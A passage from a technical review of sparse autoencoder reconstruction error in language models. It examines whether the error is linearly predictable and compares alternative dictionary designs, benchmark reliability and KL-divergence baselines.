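If the error holds non-linear representations, a restricted non-linear decoder should recover some information from the full activation that no linear decoder can. That information should be missing or degraded in the SAE's reconstruction. Edits of the right non-linear form should change how the model uses the information, and linear edits should not. The same method should find nothing in an untrained network. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the error consisted only of dense directions, multidimensional features or unused noise, since linear methods should work on the first two.

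Wider dictionaries and multi-dimensional latents should also fail to produce a latent that indicates this information, though they may still reduce the error. For example, more active latents would preserve more layers of an onion, but none of them would indicate a token's position. A lower FVU is therefore not evidence against this account.

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that a linear map of the activation can't predict. Finding it doesn't show that the error holds non-linear representations either, because the SAE's encoder can also produce it.

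## How much of the error a linear map can predict, and what that shows

An activation fully determines its own reconstruction error, so a flexible enough predictor could predict the error exactly by reproducing the SAE's computation. A linear map can't do that, but it can predict error in directions that the dictionary represents poorly, so its success should depend on what the error consists of. Engels and colleagues used this idea to split the error into a part that a linear map can predict and a part that it can't, and studied each separately.

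### Predicting the error's length and direction

Engels and colleagues tested 329 published SAEs from the Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Llama Scope suite for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest. The models all have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so there was little risk of overfitting.

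They fitted two linear predictors for each SAE, each with a constant term that the formulas leave out:

$$a^\top x \approx \|x - \hat{x}\|^2, \qquad Bx \approx x - \hat{x}.$$

The first predicts only the squared length of the error, and the second predicts the whole vector. The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

The error's length was very predictable, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95 that was lowest in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss, did much worse beyond the first few layers.

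Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error is mostly a sum of missing features. If the features are perpendicular, the squared length of the error is the sum of their squared sizes. A linear probe can estimate this sum by giving feature $i$ the weight $\mathbb{E}[w_i^2]/\mathbb{E}[w_i]$, where $w_i$ is the feature's size. The estimate is exact when each feature has a fixed size whenever it is active. When sizes follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the estimate has a correlation of 0.90 with the true value. (The paper reports 0.73, but the terms in its formula give 0.90.) A linear probe could not predict the squared length of Gaussian noise centred on zero, since a large deviation is as likely to be negative as positive.

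But if an SAE does worse on mathematics than on recipes, and the model has a direction for mathematics, a linear probe along that direction will predict larger errors on mathematical text, whatever those errors contain. Being able to predict the error's size therefore shows that errors are systematic, which is weaker than showing that they are made of features.

The error vector was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 that fell as the dictionary grew or more latents were active. If $B$ were only undoing shrinkage, the predicted error would point along the activation. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two, so $B$ was doing more than undoing shrinkage.

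### A part that does not shrink with width

The prediction $Bx$ is the linear error, and whatever remains of the reconstruction error is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues measure the second as a share of the activation's variance:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big).$$

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, so wider dictionaries mostly reduced the linear error. The nonlinear share fell when L0 rose. At four other layers, it seemed to fall somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to be sure.

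For layer 20, Engels and colleagues then fitted a curve to the total error of SAEs with an L0 near 60. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the fit as

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. That comes to 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million. The curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests three parts: absent features that a bigger dictionary would learn, linear error that would remain at any size, and nonlinear error. The boundary between the first two depends on extrapolating the curve, so it is no more secure than the constant that Gao and colleagues found.

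The pattern also held for individual tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well, though the prediction got worse as the difference in size grew. Per-token linear error shrank as SAEs got wider, while nonlinear error hardly changed. Adding the length of the nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

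This could save researchers some money, since they can predict where a large SAE will fail before training it. It is less useful for telling the accounts apart, because anything that a wider dictionary fails to remove will stay on the same tokens, whether it is noise, a dense direction or a poorly reconstructed circle.

### How different are the two parts?

If the split is meaningful, the parts should behave differently. They do, but not by much.

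The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error, both taken from one layer 20 SAE with 16,000 latents. About half of that SAE's error was linear and half nonlinear. The new SAEs failed to explain 59% of the variance of the nonlinear error and 54% of the variance of the linear error. A language model also wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each kind of error and used them to predict where the latents were active. Its predictions were about five points better for latents from the linear error.

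The nonlinear error has some structure, because an SAE can explain 41% of it, and a sparse code recovers far less of isotropic noise. The comparison also uses only one original SAE, and a gap of five percentage points is small for two things that are supposed to be different in kind.

Engels and colleagues then replaced the activation at layer 20 with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much better the model's predictions were than with the reconstruction alone. Each part repaired roughly as much of the damage as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore does harm the predictions. This doesn't show that the nonlinear error carries information of its own, because restoring part of a badly reconstructed feature would also help.

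Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. One replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds a code for each activation step by step, adding the latents that best match what is still unexplained and adjusting the values of those already chosen. The dictionary and the number of active latents per token stayed the same. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear share hardly changed. They suspect that pursuit mainly fixes easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage.

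The other approach used SAEs from earlier in the model, whose reconstructions may contain what the current SAE's lacks. Linear maps from those SAEs predicted 4% to 14% of the variance of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and 6% to 10% of the total error. This is useful for tracing a computation from layer to layer, but it leaves most of both errors unexplained.

### The authors' reading

Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. They assume that introduced error is not linearly predictable at all, which they consider reasonable because an SAE is a nonlinear function. If the dense part and the absent features also lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features, $B$ recovers them exactly and leaves only introduced error.

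This reading matters because someone who accepts it could stop worrying about the part of the error that a linear map fails to predict. A commenter on the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* took the paper to mean that half of the error contains features not yet learned and the other half contains mistakes by the SAE. The commenter argued that the explanation would be "pretty boring" if only the nonlinear half turned out to matter to the model.

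Engels and colleagues validated the method on data whose composition they knew. They took a layer 20 SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and treated them as new activations. They passed these through the same SAE with part of the dictionary masked, which created absent features. They added Gaussian noise to the new activations to stand in for the dense part, and to the SAE's output to stand in for introduced error. The estimates had correlations with the true amounts of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error, but each had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.14 with the other kind of noise.

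These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Noise added to the output is independent of the activation, so no linear map can predict it. The test therefore assumes that introduced error can't be linearly predicted, which is the assumption that most needs checking. Real introduced error is a function of the activation, and some of it is linear. If an SAE made every value 10% too small, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. A correlation also shows only that an estimate rises and falls with the true value, so the estimate could still be consistently too high or too low.

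The gradient pursuit result is also some evidence against the reading. If the nonlinear error came mostly from the encoder, a better encoder should have reduced it. The reading could still be right if the mistakes come from wrong directions in the dictionary, or if the SAE leaves out features it has learned because it can use only a limited number of latents on each token. That limit would explain why nonlinear error falls when L0 rises but not when the dictionary grows.

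### Three worked cases

Simple examples show what a linear map does with error of a known kind.

Suppose a dense direction $u$, such as one for token position, is perpendicular to everything the dictionary covers. The activation is $x = z + qu$, where the SAE reconstructs $z$ perfectly and has no latent for $u$, so the error is $qu$. The map $B = uu^\top$ projects the activation onto $u$ and returns exactly $qu$, so $R^2 = 1$. This holds whatever $q$ is, including the value of a feature missing from the dictionary that appears once in a million tokens, or noise that the model never uses.

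Now suppose that noise shares a direction with features the SAE has learned. Along that direction the activation is $s + \nu$, where the signal $s$ has variance $\tau^2$ and the independent noise $\nu$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The SAE reconstructs $s$ perfectly and leaves $\nu$ as the error. A linear map sees only the sum, and the best it can do is to multiply that sum by a constant:

$$b = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{b^2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

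If the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, $R^2$ is 10%. The same noise would have counted as entirely linear error along $u$, but here 90% of it counts as nonlinear, even though the SAE has made no mistake.

In this case, the linear error is $0.1(s+\nu)$, so the nonlinear error is $0.9\nu - 0.1s$, which contains a faint negative copy of the signal, even though the SAE reconstructed the signal perfectly. Something like this seems to happen in practice, because Engels and colleagues could predict half of the nonlinear error at layer 20 with a linear map of the reconstruction. They warn that this figure may mislead, since the reconstruction is part of the formula for the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error may therefore have been relearning features the original SAE already had, which would help explain why its latents were nearly as interpretable as the original's.

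The last case is the earlier example of activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, where eight latents with only the nearest one active leave a mean squared error of 0.05. By symmetry, the best linear map from the activation to the error multiplies the activation by a constant $c$. The error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so its dot product with the activation equals its own squared length, which averages 0.05. Since the activation has length 1, $c = 0.05$. The prediction then has a variance of $0.05^2$, which is 5% of the error's variance. The other 95% is nonlinear, although the feature lies in a plane.

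A linear map would also predict little of the error from missing the inner layers of an onion representation. If an SAE recovered the first two tokens of a three-token onion with scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16 but lost the third, a linear map would predict about 2% of the error. The nonlinear error here would come from a non-linear representation, but noise accompanying a strong signal could give the same figure.

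Every account can in fact produce either kind of error:

| Source of the error | Mostly linear if | Mostly nonlinear if |
|---|---|---|
| Unused noise | It lies where learned features have little variance | It shares directions with much stronger features |
| Absent features and dense directions | They are perpendicular to what the dictionary covers | They overlap heavily with it |
| Multidimensional features | The dictionary has no latents for their subspace | Latents tile the subspace finely |
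| Non-linear representations | The dictionary has no latents for the directions involved | The SAE reconstructs only the strongest components |
| The SAE's own mistakes | It shrinks all values by the same proportion | It drops latents on tokens where their features are weak |

What the linear map detects is where the error lies relative to the reconstruction. Neither part maps onto one account.

### The share that any error would give

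The three cases follow a common rule. Suppose the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, so that scaling the reconstruction up or down would not improve it. Multiplying the activation by the SAE's own FVU then always predicts a share of the error equal to that FVU. A full linear map can only do better, which gives

$$R^2 \ge \text{FVU}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \le \text{FVU}\,(1 - \text{FVU}).$$

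If an SAE misses 25% of the variance, a linear map can predict at least 25% of the variance in its error, whatever the error consists of. Only the amount by which $R^2$ exceeds this minimum is informative.

Gemma Scope seems to meet the condition. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured how much rescaling would improve Gemma Scope's reconstructions and found that they were already very close to the best size. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but that need not be shrinkage. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction and makes up a fifth of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction will be 11% shorter than the activation even without shrinkage.

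At layer 20 with 16,000 latents, a linear map could predict about half of the error, compared with a minimum of 0.31 for an error of that size. So the error was more concentrated in directions the SAE neglected than its size alone would require. This is decent evidence for absent features or dense directions, though noise in quiet directions could also explain it. However, the excess over the minimum shrinks with width. If the nonlinear share stays near 0.155, half of 0.31, then at a million latents $R^2$ would be 0.29 and the minimum 0.22. At the fitted limit of 0.186, the excess would disappear. These figures are rough, but they cast doubt on Engels and colleagues' proposal to estimate the dense part from the gap between the two curves at very large sizes, because some gap would remain even if the model had no dense part.

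The rule also explains a failed experiment by Engels and colleagues. They repeated their validation on sums of about 100 random vectors, drawn from a pool of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. They simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the vectors and added no noise, so all of the error came from absent features. On their reading, a linear map should have recovered this error. They expected the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together to follow a straight line as they left out more vectors, but it fell and then rose again, tracing a parabola.

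We should expect a parabola if the missing vectors overlap with the others in every direction. If these missing vectors carry a share $p$ of the variance, the linear map recovers a share $p$ of the error, and the nonlinear FVU is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the activation's variance would count as nonlinear error, even though the data contained only sparse one-dimensional features and the simulated SAE introduced no mistakes.

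As Engels and colleagues point out, random vectors are often poor stand-ins for real activations, because real features vary more in strength and share directions less evenly. But the method worked on data that came from directions an SAE had already found. If the features that SAEs miss overlap with one another more than the features they find do, the failed test on random vectors may better indicate how the method performs on the missed features.

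### Later tests and challenges

O'Neill and colleagues come closest to a replication. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, again at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the three measurements. Their SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at a similar L0. The length and direction of the error were less predictable, and the nonlinear FVU was higher. They conclude that an SAE trained on a narrow domain captures most of that domain's linear structure and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear error.

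Part of this result may be automatic, because an SAE with a lower FVU also has a lower minimum $R^2$. The higher nonlinear FVU is more interesting, because it is measured as a share of the activation's variance, as in Engels and colleagues' work. A higher value means more nonlinear error in absolute terms, even though the total error shrank. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, which is hard to reconcile with this increase. If the measurement is right, the amount of nonlinear error depends on how the SAE was trained and is not a fixed property of the model. That would make introduced error a more likely main source than noise or non-linear representations. But the L0 of their SAEs rose with width, from 20 to about 650, so they did not test whether nonlinear error stays constant at a fixed L0.

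Their gain in variance explained shows that training text matters. Similarly, Dorrell found that SAEs of several sizes trained on web text left patterns in the error on code that an optimal dictionary would have absorbed. At least some of what Gemma Scope misses on specialised text is probably ordinary features that a different training set would have captured.

The main statistic in Engels and colleagues' paper is the plain average of the $R^2$ values for each dimension of the error. Shi and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as the share of the total variance predicted. For example, if an error has two dimensions, one with 90% of the variance and an $R^2$ of 0.2 and the other with 10% and an $R^2$ of 0.8, the average is 0.5, but the map predicts only 26% of the total variance. The abstract of Engels and colleagues' paper describes about half of the error vector as linearly predictable,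 which may not hold for total variance.

The survey also argues against treating the two parts as different in kind. According to the survey, the error does contain systematic omissions, but the part a linear map can predict need not consist of interpretable features, and the remainder need not consist of non-linear ones. If some of the introduced error is linear, the method will also overestimate the dense part.

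Engels and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, adding a small dense channel beside the sparse latents. If a few neglected directions make up much of the linear error, this channel should recover it. The channel would recover little of the error from a finely tiled circle, which a linear map can barely predict.

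## Whether dictionaries of a different form absorb the error

If an SAE leaves an error because some structure doesn't fit its form, a dictionary with a more suitable form should leave less. A lower error is evidence for this only if the new dictionary beats an ordinary SAE of equal budget, and the improvement should appear in the model's predictions as well as in the variance explained. No design has clearly passed this test on the residual stream. Some lower the error by using a larger budget, while others describe the activations better but leave at least as much unexplained.

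### What an equal budget means

An SAE's budget consists of its parameters, most of them in the encoder and decoder matrices, and its L0. A new design can easily match one of these and exceed the other. Combined dense-and-sparse coding, which Tasissa and colleagues (2022) studied, is a simple example. Applied to activations, it adds $r$ directions that are always on:

$$\hat{x} = A\,u(x) + W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad u(x) = Bx.$$

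The channel adds few parameters because $A$ has only $r$ columns, but it sets $r$ more values on every token. Some of the improvement would come from fitting noise, and if $r$ equals the dimension of the activation, the channel can reproduce every activation exactly.

Removing $r$ latents from the sparse part makes the comparison fair, but the test can miss dense directions that are in the error. In the earlier example, 20 dense directions each carried 0.3% of the variance and the weakest active latent removed 0.4%. A channel for those 20 directions would lower the FVU by 6 percentage points, but the 20 latents it displaced would have lowered it by at least 8. So a gain at equal L0 is good evidence for dense directions, but the lack of a gain is only weak evidence against them.

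An ordinary SAE can represent strong dense directions with the dense latents that Sun and colleagues' ablate-and-retrain experiment traced to the model, so a side channel helps only with what those latents don't capture. Delisle and Tan added an always-on direction, the smallest possible side channel, and at equal L0 it made a large difference only in Qwen.

### Linear side channels

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear channel to it, which they call a skip connection:

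$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

Because the target is the MLP's output and not $x$, the channel can't match it just by copying its input. They replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's output and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss (its usual measure of prediction error) rose.

| Model | Latents | Active | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
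|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The number of latents and the number active are equal within each row. The skip matrix adds only about 1% to the parameters, but it is on for every token and can use every dimension, which is 768 in Pythia-160M against 32 active latents. So the parameters nearly match and the number of values per token doesn't. The comparison with the plain transcoder is the cleanest because only the skip connection differs, and there the damage fell by 41% and 60%. (The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that its training had not gone equally well both times.)

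Dense directions would produce this gain, but so could sparse features that the MLP transmits linearly. A linear map passes these on without using a latent, however rare they are. It seems safer to conclude that a fair part of what these dictionaries miss is linear in the MLP's input.

The skip connection doesn't make the labels of the latents worse. On one of the automated tests, in which a language model checks descriptions of latents against examples, the average score was 85.4% without the skip connection and 86.4% with it. But the skip matrix itself has no labels, so some of the error has moved into another component that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. They also suggest turning a skip transcoder into a dictionary for the residual stream by adding the identity matrix to the skip connection, which would pass through everything already in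 the stream without labels.

### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, apply a linear map across layers. Much of an activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, and they argue that separate SAEs waste capacity by learning it again at each one. They select several layers and fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from each to the next. The SAE at the later layer trains only on what the map fails to predict. The reconstruction then combines the two:

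$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1},$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction at the earlier layer and $\hat{r}_{m+1}$ is the SAE's output.

They compared ReSAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, using 65,536 latents per layer and an L0 (number of active latents) between 40 and 320. ReSAEs explained less variance at every L0, from 78.0% to 86.4%, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for the ordinary SAEs. Yet when every SAE received the unmodified activations, substituting ReSAEs at all four layers harmed the model's predictions less than substituting ordinary SAEs. At an L0 of 320, the cross-entropy with ReSAEs was 2.398, against 2.260 for the intact model.

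In a more realistic test, later SAEs read activations that the earlier substitutions had already changed. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing between four and seven layers raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. Even an increase of 0.74 doubles the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens its predictions are spread across.

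Poduval and colleagues conclude that their method moves capacity towards the information that later layers use. But some of the improvement could come from a ReSAE's extra latents, because the latent budgets are less equal than they look. In the test with unmodified inputs, the substitution at the last layer overwrites the effects of all the others, so only that reconstruction matters. An ordinary SAE builds it from $k$ latents, while a ReSAE also uses the reconstructions at the three earlier layers, for a total of up to $4k$ latents.

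Another reason to expect ReSAEs to do well in the realistic test is that the method subtracts the predictable effect of earlier substitutions before the activation reaches the next SAE. This keeps the SAE's input closer to what it was trained on, which limits how errors build up, whatever they contain. Like the skip connection, the map between layers carries sparse features forward as easily as dense ones. ReSAE is therefore weak evidence for dense directions, but it shows that an SAE can leave more variance unexplained yet disrupt the model less.

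### Removing what earlier text predicts

Dense information often changes slowly, as the topic of a passage does. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary based on this. They argue that an SAE's objective treats tokens as independent and assumes that each needs about the same number of latents. But they found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, grows steadily through a text. If so, a fixed number of latents should reconstruct later tokens less well, which would fit the finding by Engels and colleagues that early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

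Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at token $t$ into two codes that share one dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

An attention step computes the predictable code $z_p$ as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and $z_p$ can use any number of latents. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then represents what is new in the token with the sparse code $z_n$.

At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the new dictionary and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance on web text and 75% on code. On stories, the new dictionary explained 73% and the SAE 72%. The new dictionary should have had an advantage, because it had extra parameters for the attention step and a code without a sparsity limit. If its sparse code had as many active latents as the ordinary SAEs, the similar results are evidence against slow, contextual information being a major part of the error.

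The predictable code separated out that information. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slow and fast parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the slow part and the predictable code was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs. Clustering tokens by the predictable code grouped them by the events of a story, while clustering with ordinary SAEs grouped them by the identity of the word. Apparently the SAEs had already reconstructed the slow information but mixed it with everything else. The method can't capture dense information that earlier tokens don't predict, such as how uncertain the model is about the next word, so the error could still contain it.

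### Dictionaries of subspaces

For multidimensional features, the natural change is to let each dictionary entry be a small subspace instead of a direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) does this with groups of directions. Its model, SASA, limits how many groups are active on a token but lets all the directions in an active group vary freely. A penalty also removes dimensions that a group doesn't need.

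They also prove how expensive the alternative is. Suppose that a feature of size $t$ varies over at least a small patch of a sphere in $D$ dimensions, and an ordinary SAE can use only $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k < D$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the SAE needs at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ depends on $D$, $k$ and the size of the patch. With $D = 6$ and one active latent, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32. It multiplies it by 4 with two active latents and by 2 with three. With six active latents, six directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows how quickly a few more active latents make the problem disappear.

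In Mistral 7B, SASA represented the months with far fewer units than an ordinary SAE did. Two of its groups accounted for 67% of the activity on month names among the groups that responded to them, and one of the two contained the whole ring in calendar order. In the ordinary SAE, the 12 leading latents accounted for only 28% of the corresponding activity.

At a matched budget on GPT-2, SASA reconstructed activations worse, but it should have reconstructed them better if gaps around such features made up much of the error. Dalili and Mahdavi describe the worse reconstruction as a trade-off for other gains. They report that a few of SASA's coordinates identified members of concept families more accurately, and that it showed less absorption, in which a specific latent such as "lion" activates in place of a general one such as "starts with L".

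One reason may be that most features are one-dimensional. With 64 values per token, a dictionary can activate 64 separate directions or 16 groups of four. If each feature needs only one direction, the groups waste three quarters of those values. The penalty on dimensions could also shrink the reconstruction, so the result doesn't prove that multidimensional features add little error. But it is consistent with the earlier calculation that tiled circles leave only small gaps, and it is hard to reconcile with such gaps making up most of the error.

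### Quadratic latents

Hindupur and colleagues (2025) make a more general point about geometry: an SAE's encoder determines the shapes of the regions its latents can detect. A latent in an ordinary SAE is active on one side of a plane. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) replace this with a weighted sum of squares,

$$z = x^\top W x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2,$$

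where the $v_j$ are perpendicular directions and the weights $\lambda_j$ can be negative. With two directions that span the weekday plane and equal weights, one latent would respond equally to all seven days. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, notes that combined latents can also respond to cones, which is the shape that GPT-2's calendar circles form when their radius varies.

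Dooms and colleagues report that latents combining several squares systematically lower the reconstruction error in language models, and that multidimensional shapes are very common there. However, their autoencoder reconstructs $xx^\top$, the table of all products between pairs of the activation's entries, and errors on that scale are not comparable with an ordinary FVU. Take an activation of length 1 and a reconstruction that misses a share $f$ of its squared length, at right angles to what it recovers. The relative squared error in the products is

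$$1 - (1-f)^2,$$

which is 36% when $f$ is 20%. The products are also the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the sign has to come from somewhere else before anyone can put the reconstruction back into the model and test its behaviour.

The shapes in these results still lie in linear subspaces, so they are better evidence for multidimensional features than for non-linear representations. But in principle, a quadratic latent can read some codes that a linear one can't. In the three-token onion, if no token repeats, the value along the direction for "a" is 0.16 when "a" comes third and 0, 0.4 or 1 otherwise. No threshold isolates 0.16, but a quadratic function can be positive near 0.16 and zero or negative at the other values. If tokens can repeat, the values with "a" third and those without it alternate seven times in increasing order, and a quadratic in that one value can't separate them.

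### Interaction terms

Claflin's interaction model gave much larger gains when it was trained together with the SAE than when it was added afterwards. Joint training reduced the error by 41.3% and the KL divergence, which measures how far the substitution shifts the model's next-token probabilities, by about 52%.

Very little of this came from interactions. The weighted sum of latents alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and the products of latents alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so including the products added only one percentage point.

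If the weighted sum uses the same active latents as the decoder, it again adds nothing that an ordinary SAE couldn't express. Claflin reports that the added components hold 32.3% of the model's 496 million parameters, about as many as a second decoder, and compares the model with an SAE that lacks them. The larger model may have learned faster, since training used only 5 million tokens, while Poduval and colleagues used 500 million per SAE. If the weighted sum instead uses latents that TopK has switched off, it adds a dense input to the reconstruction that L0 doesn't count, so equal L0 doesn't mean the two models are equally sparse. Neither possibility gives much evidence for non-linear representations.

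### Matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead of the decoder. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, whose repeated subtraction is almost the same as the procedure for decoding an onion representation. If the tokens' directions are perpendicular and no token repeats, the encoder selects the tokens in order, so the selection order recovers the sequence, which can't be recovered from the labels alone.

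A lower error from a pursuit encoder is still poor evidence of a non-linear code. Matching pursuit SAEs also had the lowest error on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, which contained only sparse sums of fixed directions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder of ordinary SAEs with a different pursuit method, without retraining the dictionary, the error barely fell. If a pursuit SAE reduces the error by more than this, much of the gain would have to come from the dictionary adapting to the new encoder.

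The same control could be applied to other designs. If a subspace dictionary or a side channel lowers the error on synthetic data that lacks the structure it is meant to capture, the same improvement on a language model could be due to the design's flexibility alone.

### How finely the benchmarks can measure

Many of these comparisons also rely on SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench by rerunning tests with new random seeds, following SAEs through training, and checking scores against synthetic data with known features.

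Two tests performed poorly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents tied to one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse by more than classifiers for related concepts do. At several settings, SAEs scored worse on this test the longer they trained. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted association. On synthetic data, with this test at its usual setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary.

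The measures that matter most for the reconstruction error were better at distinguishing SAEs. Chanin compared each measure's spread across four quite different SAEs with its random variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for cross-entropy. It was between 5 and 7 for the best probing test, which classifies text from a few latents, and 1.8 for automated interpretability scores.

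Small differences between dictionaries are harder to measure. Chanin also trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only 7 of 34 metrics. It accounted for 39% of the variation in explained variance, but only 16% in cross-entropy and 12% in KL divergence. So a modest gain in explained variance can be real even when its effect on the model's behaviour is too small to measure reliably.

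By this standard, the skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE is probably real in Gemma 2 2B but could be noise in Pythia-410M (0.43% against 0.49%). One of ReSAE's gains on Gemma 2 9B could also be noise. Its score for targeted probe perturbation with latents removed at every layer rose by 0.032, from 0.220 to 0.252, but Chanin found that single runs of that test must differ by about 0.04 to 0.08 at two common settings before the difference is reliable. Its accuracy on a probing test with one latent rose from 0.786 to 0.840, which is more than the corresponding threshold of 0.035. These thresholds come from another SAE, so they are only a rough guide.

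A metric can also give consistent results without measuring what a researcher wants to know. In the test of four similar variants, one variant scored highest on explained variance in all three training runs, while another scored highest in all three on the best probing test with five latents.

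## Whether the model uses what the error contains

A lower reconstruction error is worth having only if the model uses what the SAE was missing. Most studies substitute the reconstruction for the activation at one layer and measure the shift in the model's predictions as a KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is its probability after the substitution. KL is stricter than the model's loss, which depends only on the token that actually comes next. If the substitution leaves the right token at 20% but reshuffles all the others, the loss stays the same while the KL can be large. It may even be too strict, since some of the reshuffling could be noise that nobody needs to explain.

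### A random error of the same size

Any change to an activation disturbs the model somewhat, so the KL needs a baseline. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, Wes Gurnee replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, using 2 million tokens. For residual-stream SAEs, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller gap makes sense there, because replacing an attention output changes only one of the contributions that add up to the residual stream.

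If the error were isotropic noise, the two substitutions should have done about equal damage. Gurnee also ruled out two simple explanations for the gap:

- The reconstructions were shorter than the activations. But shortening the original activation to the same length caused almost no KL, and stretching the reconstruction back to full length made its KL slightly worse.
- SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another, while random errors would not. But when Gurnee changed only token 32 of each text, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL at that token, and the gap persisted over the tokens that followed.

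The gap varied a lot. Gurnee drew 500 random vectors for a single token and repeated this in several texts. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random vector, while others did far more. The gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens seem to be hard for SAEs throughout the network.

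### A fairer baseline

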